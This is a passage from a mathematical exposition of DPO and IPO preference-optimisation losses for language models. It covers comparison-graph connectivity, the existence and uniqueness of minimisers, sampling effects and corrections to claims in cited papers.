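A connected graph guarantees one minimiser for a given dataset, but that minimiser can depend heavily on a few verdicts. For example, we can add a single comparison of y₁ with y₂ to the four responses from the start of this section. If y₁ wins, IPO's unique minimiser at τ = 0.1 gives y₁ a probability of 0.987 and y₂ 0.007. If y₂ wins, the two probabilities swap. If judges in general prefer y₁ to y₂ 60% of the time, IPO would give y₁ about 0.73 and y₂ about 0.27 with many comparisons. With only one comparison, the probabilities are far from these values whichever response wins.

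Rare responses cause the same problem when the pairs are independent draws. Suppose μ = (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), all three responses are evenly matched, and we collect 1,000 pairs. About 490 pairs compare y₁ with y₂, another 490 contain the same response twice, and only about 20 compare y₃ with one of the others. Over those 20 comparisons, the observed win rate of y₃ has a standard error of √(0.25/20), or 0.11. IPO divides the win rate by τ, so at τ = 0.1 the log-ratio of y₃ relative to the other two has a standard error of 1.1, which is a factor of three in the odds. If π_ref equals μ, the correct probability of y₃ is 0.01, and one standard error in either direction gives 0.003 or 0.03. The log-ratio difference between y₁ and y₂ has a standard error of only 0.22.

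Reducing the error for y₃ to 0.1 would take about 2,500 comparisons that include it, and so about 126,000 pairs in total. A small dataset may not connect y₃ to the other responses at all. With only 100 pairs, there is a 14% chance that none of them compares y₃ with another response. The minimisers of the empirical loss would then have a free dimension, even though the population loss has a unique minimiser.

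At the same τ, DPO is more sensitive to p than IPO because it fits d to log(p/(1 − p))/τ, which changes four times as fast as IPO's target when p is near one half. The standard error for y₃ is then about 4.5, which corresponds to a factor of about 90 in the odds.

An analogy with electrical circuits extends these calculations to any comparison graph. Replace every comparison with a resistor of one ohm, and let Ω(y, y′) be the effective resistance, meaning the resistance that an ohmmeter would show between y and y′. Comparisons of the same pair act in parallel, so n of them have a resistance of 1/n. Along a chain, the resistances add. When the responses are evenly matched and the verdicts independent, each verdict adds 1 or −1 to a response's wins minus losses, with variance one. Passing this noise through the Laplacian equations gives

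standard error of u(y) − u(y′) = √Ω(y, y′) / (2τ).

In the example with the rare response, Ω(y₁, y₃) is about 1/20, which again gives 1.1. Verdicts vary less when the responses are unevenly matched, so the formula then gives an upper limit.

By the formula, the standard error depends on which pairs are compared, even when the number of pairs stays the same. Suppose judges make 100 comparisons on each of nine pairs among ten evenly matched responses. The minimiser is unique whether the pairs form a chain or all include the same central response, but the standard errors differ. In the chain, the resistance between the two ends is 0.09 and the standard error at τ = 0.1 is 1.5, a factor of 4.5 in the odds. With a central response, the resistance between any two others is 0.02 and the standard error is 0.7, a factor of two.

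Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that resistance also limits how accurately scores can be estimated under the Bradley–Terry model. They use the same kind of least squares, with log(p/(1 − p)) as the target for each pair. When each edge has many comparisons, the relative error of their method scales with the square root of R/k, where R is the graph's resistance and k is the number of comparisons per edge. They also prove that no method can do much better, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for how unequal the items are, so a better estimator can't make up for a badly connected set of pairs.

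For the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is what tabular DPO computes, Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in every score difference at once. Up to a constant factor, the error for n responses is at most

√(Ω(y, y′) log n) + (log n)²/λ₂.

λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. The Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue for each component, so λ₂ is zero when the graph is disconnected and small when it is nearly disconnected. The bound's first term depends on the particular pair, and its second on the weakest part of the whole graph. Dividing the bound by τ converts it into log-ratios. The bound holds for large n and assumes a limited spread of true scores and a λ₂ that grows faster than (log n)², so it is only a rough guide for a prompt with a handful of responses.

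Han, Luo and Xu also consider pairs chosen at random. They show that all the estimated score differences converge to the true ones if every pair's chance of selection exceeds (log n)/n by a further logarithmic factor. A random graph becomes connected when the chance of including each edge is roughly (log n)/n. For 100 responses to a prompt, that means about 230 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

### Coverage and the curvature of the loss

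Training rarely reaches an exact minimum, so it also matters how far a policy can be from the intended one when its loss is almost as low as possible. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, answer this for DPO, IPO and related methods. They assume that some policy π* in the permitted class has the best possible d for every pair. For DPO with Bradley–Terry judges, this is the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective. If the population loss of π is within ε of the loss of π*, they prove that

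KL(π* ‖ π) ≤ √(ε/κ) + √(Cε/κ) + (e^B/2)(Cε/κ),

averaged over prompts. B is a limit on the size of d, κ measures the curvature of the loss and C measures coverage.

The proof first uses the curvature of the loss. If the loss bends sharply around its minimum, a policy with nearly minimal loss must have nearly correct log-ratio differences on the data, with a mean squared error of at most 2ε/κ. Coverage then extends this bound from the data to the responses that π* would produce, where the mean squared error can be up to C times as large. The last step converts the log-ratio errors into a KL divergence, which introduces a factor of e^B.

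C only needs to be at least π*(y)/μ(y) for every response y. If π* gives y₃ a probability of 1/3 and μ gives it 0.01, then C must be at least about 33 for that response. This requirement is much weaker than the global coverage condition discussed earlier, which applied to every policy. But Agarwal and colleagues also assume that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently. If the pairs are chosen instead, small errors on individual comparisons can add up along a chain of comparisons, so a similar bound would have to include a measure of connectivity such as λ₂.

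The bound's numerical values are of little use for language models. The theorem requires every log-probability to be at most B/4 in absolute value, so a 50-token response with probability e^(−100) requires B to be at least 400, which makes the last term enormous. The bound is more useful for comparing the DPO and IPO losses. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas DPO's curvature is τ²σ(τd)σ(−τd), which shrinks exponentially as d grows. When d is large, a policy can therefore change a lot with almost no change in its DPO loss.

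Agarwal and colleagues tested the comparison on TL;DR, a standard dataset for summarising online posts. They started from a 770-million-parameter T5 language model fine-tuned on human summaries, and trained it with either the logistic loss of DPO or the squared loss of IPO. They also tried a variant of each loss with π_ref replaced by a constant. They used another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare the trained models' summaries with those of the starting model. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it peaked at a similar point and stayed much more stable.

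By the end of training, the average d was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. A d of 73 means that training had multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser by more than 10^31. The paper gives the corresponding curvatures as 0.00066 and 2.0. These numbers match the curvature with respect to βd, where the strength parameter β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO. The theorem uses the curvature with respect to d itself, which is β² times as large, or 0.0000066 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO. IPO's curvature is then about 75,000 times DPO's instead of 3,000 times, which strengthens the paper's argument.

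The experiment used the same data for both losses, so it supports the role of curvature but does not test coverage. Its other measurements are relevant to the free dimensions, though, because they show that the log-probabilities of the preferred and the rejected summaries both fell during training, mildly with the squared loss and steeply with the logistic loss. No comparison linked these summaries to the many others that the model could have written, so neither loss had a term to stop the total probability of the compared summaries from falling.

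## Does DPO have a minimiser at all?

If the comparison graph is connected, IPO has exactly one minimiser, but DPO has at most one and may have none. If a response wins all its comparisons, the DPO loss keeps falling as that response becomes more likely relative to the ones it beat, so no policy minimises the loss. Whether DPO has a minimiser therefore depends on which response won each comparison.

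### DPO as a Bradley–Terry fit

For a tabular policy, minimising the DPO loss amounts to fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. Let θ(y) = τu(y), and let w(y, y′) be the number of times y beat y′. The DPO loss, added up over all the records for a prompt, is

Σ w(y, y′) log(1 + exp(θ(y′) − θ(y))),

where the sum runs over ordered pairs. This is the negative log-likelihood of the verdicts under a Bradley–Terry model with scores θ. Every list of finite scores gives a policy, π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(θ(y)/τ)/Z, and every policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref comes from such a list.

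Neither π_ref nor τ appears in the sum. We use them only afterwards, to convert the scores into a policy. So if the verdicts have no finite best-fitting scores, changing τ or π_ref will not produce them.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives one equation for each response:

Σ n(y, y′) σ(θ(y) − θ(y′)) = wins of y,

where n(y, y′) is again the number of comparisons and the sum runs over y′. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for y. With finite scores, this number is above zero and below the number of comparisons that include y. The equation therefore has no solution if y lost all its comparisons or won them all.

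### The condition on the graph of wins

The graph of wins has an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. It is strongly connected if a chain of arrows leads from every response to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) uses this graph to restate Lester Ford's 1957 theorem that the Bradley–Terry likelihood has a finite maximum, unique up to a constant added to all the scores, if and only if the graph is strongly connected. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) also credits an earlier proof by Ernst Zermelo, from 1929. For tabular DPO, this means that exactly one policy minimises the loss if and only if the arrows strongly connect all the responses that π_ref can produce.

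To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that no chain of wins leads from y to y′. Let A contain y and every response reachable from y by a chain of wins. No member of A has beaten a response outside A, since that response would then belong to A. Adding the same amount t to the score of every response outside A leaves score differences within each group unchanged. In any comparison between the groups, the response outside A won, so the loss on that record keeps falling as t grows. If there is at least one such record, no finite scores minimise the loss. If there are none, the comparison graph is disconnected and any minimiser is not unique.

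The condition is also sufficient. Take K responses and N records, and let R be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Because the graph is strongly connected, a chain of at most K − 1 wins leads from the lowest-scoring response to the highest-scoring one, with each response beating the next. Scores rise by R along this chain, so at least one winner scores at least R/(K − 1) below the loser, and that record contributes more than R/(K − 1) to the loss. Equal scores give a total loss of N log 2, so any scores with R above (K − 1)N log 2 have a higher loss than equal scores. We can therefore restrict the search to a closed, bounded set of score differences, on which the continuous loss attains its minimum. The minimiser is unique up to adding a constant to every score, because the loss is strictly convex in the score differences and the graph is connected.

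For DPO to have a minimiser, unique or not, each connected component of the comparison graph must be strongly connected. Equivalently, for every recorded win of y over y′, some chain of wins must lead back from y′ to y.

DPO can lack a minimiser even when every response has both a win and a loss. Suppose y₁ and y₂ have beaten each other once, y₃ and y₄ have beaten each other once, and y₁ has also beaten y₃. No chain of wins leads from y₃ or y₄ to y₁ or y₂, so the loss on y₁'s win over y₃ can get arbitrarily close to zero without raising the loss on the other records. The two opposing verdicts within each pair together contribute at least 2 log 2, with equality when the two scores are equal. The total loss can therefore approach 4 log 2, or about 2.77, but never reach it. As the loss approaches this bound, the probabilities under a uniform reference policy approach (½, ½, 0, 0).

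The same behaviour occurs in logistic regression, of which the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use results from logistic regression to analyse datasets that fail Ford's condition. In such datasets, some fitted win probabilities are 0 or 1, but the others can still be informative. In the example, the fitted probability is 1/2 for the two responses within each pair and 0 or 1 for responses from different pairs.

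### A ranking and a cycle

Azar and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses and one verdict on each pair. Up to relabelling, only two outcomes are possible. In their dataset D1, the verdicts form a ranking, with y_a beating y_b, y_b beating y_c and y_a beating y_c. In D2, the first two verdicts are the same but y_c beats y_a, so the verdicts form a cycle.

For D1, consider policies with log-ratios u = s(1, 0, −1). The difference d is s for two of the records and 2s for the third, so the average DPO loss is

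⅓[2 log(1 + e^(−τs)) + log(1 + e^(−2τs))].

This falls towards zero as s grows, and no finite s reaches zero. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the values are:

| s | Average DPO loss | π(y_a) | π(y_b) | π(y_c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.251 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.0045 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.00005 |
| 10 | 0.00003 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |

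The loss depends on s only through τs, so a larger τ lets a less extreme policy reach the same loss. For example, the policy at s = 0.5, (0.51, 0.31, 0.19), has a loss of 0.0045 when τ = 10, the same as the policy at s = 5 when τ = 1. But the loss still falls as s increases further, so a larger τ doesn't produce a minimiser.

IPO has a minimiser for D1. The three responses have wins minus losses of 2, 0 and −2, and the Laplacian equations give log-ratios of 1/(3τ), 0 and −1/(3τ). With a uniform reference policy, the minimiser is (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) at τ = 1. It is (0.96, 0.03, 0.001) at τ = 0.1 and close to uniform at τ = 10, so here τ does control the distance from π_ref.

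For the cycle D2, the three values of d add up to zero. Since the DPO loss is convex in d, its average over the three records is lowest when the three values are equal, which means they are all zero. The trained policy is then the reference policy, as it is for IPO. When π_ref is uniform, the uniform policy is the unique minimiser of both losses.

D1 and D2 differ in a single verdict. If the three responses are evenly matched, six of the eight possible outcomes are rankings and two are cycles, so DPO has a minimiser only a quarter of the time. Extra verdicts can also supply the missing chain. Adding one win for y_c over y_a to D1 makes the graph strongly connected, and at τ = 1 DPO's unique minimiser is then (0.48, 0.31, 0.21).

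Azar and colleagues trained policies with three logits, one per response, on D1 with both losses. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales the step for each parameter, for 18,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine records drawn with replacement. They tried several values of τ and repeated each run with ten random seeds. At every τ, DPO approached the policy that always produces y_a, whereas IPO stayed near the reference policy when τ was large. This agrees with the calculation above, except that finite logits cannot give a probability of exactly 1, though 0.99995 looks the same as 1 on a plot.

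They also suggest why RLHF may suffer less from unanimous verdicts, although its reward model has the same Bradley–Terry loss. The best-fitting rewards are infinite in RLHF too, but developers regularise its separate reward model, which DPO lacks, and this keeps the rewards finite. The second stage then has a unique optimal policy, which the KL term still pulls towards the reference policy.

### The dataset with an unseen response

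Azar and colleagues meant the third dataset, D3, to show what happens to a response that never wins. The printed version, discussed earlier, has one win each for y_a and y_b and no comparison with y_c. They report that IPO lowered the probability of y_c gradually as τ changed, whereas DPO's policy did not depend on π_ref.

These curves cannot come from the printed data. Both losses depend only on the ratio of π(y_a) to π(y_b), which does not involve the logit of y_c. The gradient for that logit is therefore always zero, and Adam never changes it. The gradients for the other two logits are equal and opposite, so Adam moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions. Random batches will make these two logits fluctuate, but from a uniform start this hardly affects π(y_c), and neither loss would drive it to zero. A gap of 0.5 between the two logits would lower π(y_c) only from 0.333 to 0.326.

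If the real dataset also contained a win for y_b over y_c, the reported pattern would follow. No chain of wins would lead from y_c to the other responses, so DPO would have no minimiser and its policy would approach (½, ½, 0) at every τ. IPO would give y_c a probability of 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.003 at τ = 0.1. The difference between the two versions matters when applying the example, because DPO drives down the probability of a response that judges saw and always rejected but has no direct effect on the logit of one they never saw.

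### How many verdicts are enough?

If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards, either response can win any comparison, so the population loss has a minimiser. The empirical loss may still lack one, because a small sample can be unanimous by chance. If a response beats its rival 80% of the time, five verdicts are unanimous 33% of the time, and a single verdict is always unanimous. The loss for a whole dataset is the sum of the losses for its prompts, so DPO has no tabular minimiser if even one prompt fails the condition. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair, as a program that compares two fixed scores does, the verdicts on that pair stay unanimous however many are collected.

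*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* points out that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results, and gives a condition on the true scores and the comparison graph under which it holds with high probability. A cruder bound is easier to use. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that a connected graph is strongly connected if both responses in every compared pair have won at least once. With n responses and at least L comparisons of each compared pair, the probability of this is at least

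1 − n(n − 1)(κ/(1 + κ))^L,

where κ is e raised to the difference between the highest and the lowest true score. For four responses of which the best beats the worst 80% of the time, κ is 4, and 25 comparisons per pair guarantee a probability above 95%. Fewer usually suffice, since a chain of wins can return through other responses.

Randomly chosen pairs among many responses are much less favourable. Azar and colleagues simulated 1,000 evenly matched responses with a uniform reference policy, so that the correct policy is also uniform, and drew 1,000 verdicts at random. On average, each response wins one comparison and loses one, but about 37% never win and about 37% never lose, so the comparison graph is not strongly connected. In training, DPO raised a few of the responses that had only wins to near certainty and pushed some that had only losses down to probabilities around e^(−57). Increasing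 τ made little difference. IPO's policy was also far from uniform at small τ, but came close as τ increased.

For 1,000 responses, it would take about 10,600 random verdicts to bring the expected number of responses without a win or without a loss down to 0.05. The same calculation helps to interpret a smaller simulation in the paper, with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 verdicts. DPO almost never has a minimiser at 100 verdicts and almost always has one at 1,000, with the change at around 500. In the simulation, both methods approached the uniform policy as the number of verdicts grew, but IPO needed far fewer verdicts than DPO at every τ tested.

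Even when a minimiser exists, it can be extreme. If y wins 99 comparisons out of 100, DPO at τ = 0.1 multiplies the reference odds by 99^10, or about 10^20.

### Minimisers with zero probabilities

So far, we have required a minimiser to give positive probability to every response that π_ref can produce. Some papers also allow probabilities of exactly zero. If a pair's loser has probability zero and its winner does not, then d is infinite, and taking σ(∞) = 1 makes the loss on that record zero. With this convention, DPO has minimisers on some datasets that fail the strong-connectivity condition.

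Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study a dataset of pairs in which no response appears twice. The policy has a separate parameter for each response. Their Proposition 1 states that for every global minimiser of the DPO loss and every positive τ, the ratio

[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] / [π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)]

goes to infinity on every pair. This ratio is e^d. Since the pairs share no responses, we can choose d separately for each one, and each record's loss approaches zero only as d grows without limit. A policy with finite logits has a finite ratio on every pair, so the proposition must refer either to sequences of policies whose loss approaches zero or to policies with exact zeros.

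Fisch and colleagues use both descriptions. In the version with zeros, a policy is a global minimiser if it gives probability zero to every losing response and a positive probability to every winning one. For example, suppose there are five responses, and the data show y₁ preferred to y₂ and y₃ preferred to y₄ but don't include y₅. A policy that gives probability one in a million to y₁, the same to y₃ and the rest to y₅ has zero loss. They conclude that DPO's global minimisers include policies that almost never produce any response from the data, and that τ can slow the optimiser's approach to such a policy but not prevent it.

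Each pair in the dataset has an arrow in only one direction, so the probability ratios within pairs diverge under DPO. Separately, the pairs are disconnected from each other and from y₅, so the loss doesn't determine each component's total probability. IPO fixes the ratios at finite values, but a policy that puts nearly all its probability on y₅ can still minimise the IPO loss.

Allowing zeros also creates a problem when a winner and a loser both have probability zero, because d then contains the ratio 0/0 and the loss on that record is undefined. We can't use continuity to assign it a value. Suppose π(y_w) = aε and π(y_l) = bε, and let ε shrink to zero. The policies approach the same point whatever a and b are, but d stays constant at a value we can set to any real number by choosing a/b. The loss on that record can therefore take any positive value near that point.

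In D1, a policy needs π(y_b) = 0 to have zero loss on the record in which y_a beats y_b, but π(y_b) > 0 to have zero loss on the record in which y_b beats y_c. No policy meets both requirements, so D1 has no minimiser even if zeros are allowed. The deterministic policy that DPO approaches in the experiment gives zero to both y_b and y_c, so its loss is undefined. In general, a policy with exact zeros can reach zero loss only if no response has both won and lost. The disjoint pairs meet this condition, so DPO has global minimisers there if zeros are allowed, but it has none for a ranking of three.

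One could instead define the loss at such a point as the lowest value it approaches nearby. The deterministic policy would then minimise the loss on D1. On the five-response dataset, however, a policy that always produces y₅ would also be a minimiser, even though it never produces either winner. DPO's global minimisers on unanimous data therefore depend on which convention the paper uses.

In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove that DPO's minimiser moves from a policy that always gives the most preferred response to the reference policy as τ increases from near zero. They explicitly require every win rate to lie strictly between 0 and 1 for this result, but not for the corresponding result for IPO. They observe that some public datasets, including the dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used, have two responses and one label per prompt,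 so the empirical win rate is always exactly 1. In that case, DPO's minimisers do not depend on π_ref at any τ, again counting limits and policies with zeros as minimisers. Hu, He and Wipf attribute π_ref's remaining influence in practice to constraints such as early stopping and weight decay, which prevent training from reaching the minimum of the loss. Label smoothing and reward distillation restore finite targets by changing the verdicts or the loss.

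### A uniqueness claim that needs one more condition

Chen and colleagues claim in Proposition 27 that the population DPO loss has a unique solution for any preference matrix P, provided μ and π_ref give every response positive probability. The entry P_ij is the probability that response i beats response j, and their definition allows any value from 0 to 1 inclusive.

Their proof rewrites the loss in terms of scores that sum to zero, uses the matrix of second derivatives to show that the loss is strictly convex, and concludes that there is a unique optimum. But strict convexity shows only that there is at most one. The function e^(−x) is strictly convex and has no minimum, and the same is true of the DPO loss on a unanimous pair.

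Two responses are enough for a counterexample. Let μ be uniform and let the first response always win, so P₁₂ = 1 and P₂₁ = 0. Up to an additive constant, the loss is ¼ log(1 + exp(θ₂ − θ₁)), which keeps decreasing as θ₁ − θ₂ grows. The proposition's first-order condition for the solution reduces here to σ(θ₂ − θ₁) = 0, which no finite scores satisfy.

The proposition becomes correct if P does not allow the responses to be split into two groups such that every member of one group beats every member of the other with certainty. Because μ covers every response and draws the two members of a pair independently, every pair has a positive chance of comparison, so the graph of wins fails to be strongly connected only if such a split exists. Requiring every off-diagonal entry of P to lie strictly between 0 and 1 is simpler but stricter than necessary. For example, in a cycle where y_a always beats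 y_b, y_b always beats y_c and y_c always beats y_a, every off-diagonal entry is 0 or 1, but the DPO minimiser still exists.

The proposition holds as stated for preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards. The gap matters when someone estimates P from a few verdicts per pair, since estimates of zero or one are then common. Chen and colleagues separately assume in a later theorem about repeated rounds of DPO that the optimal scores are bounded, which rules out divergence there.

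## Which policy the unique minimiser is

If μ covers every response that π_ref can produce and draws the two responses in each pair independently, and if DPO has a minimiser, then DPO and IPO each have exactly one minimising policy. When the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's minimiser is the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective J for their true rewards. Otherwise, it depends on which responses μ produces. IPO's minimiser depends on μ whether or not the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model.

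### When judges follow the Bradley–Terry model

Calandriello and colleagues showed that, for Bradley–Terry judges, DPO's minimiser is π_r for any such μ. π_r has the lowest possible loss on every pair, so how often each pair appears doesn't change the minimiser.

Azar and colleagues derive the same policy from a more general objective. They reward a response y with the average of Ψ(P(y beats y′)) over draws y′ from μ, where Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and subtract the usual KL term. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p. If Ψ(p) is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) and the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average is r(y) minus the mean reward under μ. That mean is the same for every response, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised, and the policy does not depend on μ.

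With Ψ(p) = p, μ does not drop out. IPO's minimiser π* is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(q(y)/τ), and q(y), the probability that y beats a draw from μ, changes with μ. Take three responses and Bradley–Terry judges who prefer y₁ to y₂ 80% of the time and y₂ to y₃ 80% of the time. They then prefer y₁ to y₃ 94% of the time. With a uniform reference policy, three choices of μ give these minimisers:

| μ | DPO at τ = 1 | IPO at τ = 0.1 |
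|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (0.76, 0.19, 0.05) | (0.92, 0.08, 0.007) |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.76, 0.19, 0.05) | (0.94, 0.05, 0.010) |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.76, 0.19, 0.05) | (0.84, 0.15, 0.009) |

The judges are the same in every row. IPO makes y₁ about 12 times as likely as y₂ in the first row, 17 times in the second and 6 times in the third.

### What DPO fits when the model is wrong

Real judges need not follow the Bradley–Terry model. When they don't, DPO's minimiser is π_r for the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards, if finite ones exist, by Proposition 4 of Azar and colleagues, described earlier. The best fit depends on μ, because μ determines how much each pair's error counts.

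Chen and colleagues give the condition that determines the fit. With θ(y) = τu(y), it says that for every response y,

Σ μ(y′) σ(θ(y) − θ(y′)) = q(y).

This is the earlier condition that predicted wins equal actual wins, averaged over draws from μ. DPO matches these averages, but its predictions for individual pairs may be badly wrong.

The left side of this equation is the same increasing function of θ(y) for every response, so a response with a higher q(y) must have a higher θ(y). IPO's log-ratio is q(y)/τ plus a constant, so it also increases with q(y). For a given μ, DPO and IPO therefore always put the log-ratios in the same order, and only the sizes of the gaps between them can differ.

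Chen and colleagues also prove that DPO's minimiser is the same for every μ with full support only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If μ puts nearly all its probability on two responses, the condition forces the difference between their scores to reproduce that pair's true win rate. A policy that satisfies the condition for every μ must therefore have scores that reproduce the win rate of every pair, which is what the Bradley–Terry model requires. With any other preferences, more data makes DPO's estimate more precise but does not remove its dependence on μ.

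### The four-response example

Azar and colleagues compare the two methods on preferences that contain a cycle. Each entry below is the probability that the row's response beats the column's:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Among the first three responses, y₁ usually beats y₂, y₂ usually beats y₃ and y₃ usually beats y₁. The fourth, y₄, beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues use a uniform reference policy and report that, at τ = 0.1, IPO picks y₄ while DPO picks y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to y₁ beating y₂ 99% of the time.

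They do not state μ. If it is uniform, q(y) is a quarter of the row sum, and solving the DPO condition numerically gives scores of −0.85, −1.37, −1.11 and 0. The minimisers are:

| Response | Row sum | IPO, τ = 0.1 | DPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1.99 | 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| y₂ | 1.51 | 0.04 | 0.000001 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| y₃ | 1.75 | 0.06 | 0.00002 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
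| y₄ | 2.75 | 0.78 | 0.9998 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

DPO favours y₄ much more strongly than IPO does, which contradicts the reported result. The 99% win rate is not enough to make DPO favour y₁, because it enters the DPO condition only through an average. Even if y₁ always beat y₂, its row sum would be 2.00, still far below 2.75. The fitted scores give y₁ only a 63% chance of beating y₂.

The log-odds version of the general objective gives more weight to near-certain wins, since the log-odds of 0.99 are 4.6 and those of 0.75 are 1.1. Outside the Bradley–Terry model this objective differs from DPO, but it doesn't favour y₁ either, because the log-odds in the first row add up to 2.40 and those in the fourth to 3.30.

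A different μ doesn't explain the disagreement. For q(y₁) to exceed q(y₄), μ must produce y₂ more than 51% of the time. With μ = (0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1), for example, q(y₁) is 0.744 and q(y₄) is 0.725, but then IPO picks y₁ as well.

DPO and IPO can rank responses differently if somebody chooses the pairs instead of drawing both responses independently. Suppose judges compare five responses only in a chain, where a beats b 99% of the time, and b beats c, c beats d and d beats e 25% of the time each. DPO adds the log-odds along the chain and gets 4.6 − 3.3 = 1.3, so it favours a over e. IPO adds the margins 2p − 1 and gets 0.98 − 1.5 = −0.52, so it favours e over a.

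Azar and colleagues also report that a larger τ does not keep DPO near the reference policy in this example. But the population minimiser does approach the reference policy as τ grows, reaching (0.25, 0.24, 0.24, 0.27) at τ = 10. Uneven sampling with some unanimous verdicts might explain both reports. The example as printed does not support the claim that DPO and IPO prefer different responses.

### Can a fixed sampling distribution rank responses correctly?

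If the minimiser depends on μ, one might hope that some sensible μ always gives a sensible ranking. Chen and colleagues test this for IPO with a uniform reference policy, using three requirements from the theory of voting:

- If one response beats every other more than half the time (a Condorcet winner), it should get the highest probability.
- Take the smallest group whose members all beat every outsider more than half the time (the Smith set). Each member should get a higher probability than any outsider.
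- If the responses can be ordered so that each beats or ties with all those after it, the probabilities should follow that order.

No fixed μ meets any of these requirements for all preferences. The proof constructs a counterexample for each μ. In the counterexample for uniform μ, y₁ beats both y₂ and y₃ 58% of the time, and y₂ beats y₃ 92% of the time. The Condorcet winner is y₁, but y₂ has a higher average win rate (0.611 against 0.556) because it beats y₃ so often. At τ = 0.1, IPO makes y₂ 1.7 times as likely as y₁. DPO also ranks y₂ first, since it orders responses by the same averages.

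Choosing μ to suit the preferences can fix the first two problems. If μ produces mostly the Condorcet winner, every other response has an average win rate below one half, while the winner's is about one half because it is mostly compared with itself. In the example, this requires y₁ to make up more than 60% of the samples if the other two share the rest equally. But choosing μ this way requires knowing a good deal about the preferences before collecting them. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating the preferences from earlier comparisons and leave the details to future work.

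The third requirement can fail for every μ. Suppose y₁ beats y₂, y₃ and y₄ with probabilities 0.55, 0.70 and 0.60, y₂ beats y₃ and y₄ with probabilities 0.80 and 0.70, and y₃ beats y₄ with probability 0.55. The correct order is y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄. However, for any opponent y′, the win rates against y′ satisfy

P(y₁) − P(y₂) + P(y₃) − P(y₄) = −0.05,

where P(y) is short for the probability that y beats y′. Averaging over opponents doesn't change this, so q(y₁) − q(y₂) and q(y₃) − q(y₄) cannot both be positive. Whatever μ is, the minimiser ranks y₂ above y₁ or y₄ above y₃.

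Strongly transitive preferences avoid these problems. Chen and colleagues define these as preferences where, whenever i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, and so on average, which means IPO respects the ranking for every μ. Bradley–Terry preferences are strongly transitive, which is why y₁ came first and y₃ last in every row of the earlier three-response table.

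### How sampling changes the gaps

Even when the ranking is safe, μ affects how strongly the policy favours the best responses. For IPO, the log-ratio difference between responses i and j is

(1/τ) Σ μ(k)[P(i beats k) − P(j beats k)].

Moving probability in μ towards higher-ranked responses increases this difference if i's advantage over j shows up mainly against strong opponents. Chen and colleagues make this precise by ranking the opponents from best to worst and averaging i's advantage over j across the top m. If that average is at least the average over all opponents for every m, then shifting μ towards the top cannot shrink the difference, and generally increases it when the win rates are distinct.

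This condition is both necessary and sufficient for the result to hold for every such shift, and ordinary Bradley–Terry preferences can violate it. In the three-response example, moving from uniform μ to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) raises the ratio of y₁ to y₂ from 12 to 17 but lowers the ratio of y₂ to y₃ from 12 to 6. Most comparisons now involve y₁, which usually beats both y₂ and y₃, so they distinguish less between y₂ and y₃.

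Chen and colleagues argue that the condition holds automatically in a setting that resembles language models, where a small head of H good responses competes and a long tail of bad ones loses to all of them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they require head rewards to be at least 0, tail rewards to be at most −δ with δ > 3 log 2, and any two head rewards to differ by at least 8(H/K + e^(−δ)), where K is the total number of responses. They conclude that favouring higher-ranked responses in μ widens the gap between every pair in the head.

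This result needs a further condition. An example with 1,000 responses, head rewards of 20, 1 and 0, and tail rewards close to −10 meets all the stated requirements. Under uniform μ, the log-ratio difference between the second and third responses is 0.00049/τ. If the first response supplies 90% of the samples and the others share the rest equally, the difference falls to 0.00005/τ. The proof relies on a lemma that requires i to have a large enough advantage over j against every head response, but the proof establishes this for only one of them. Limiting how far apart the head rewards can be would repair the argument.

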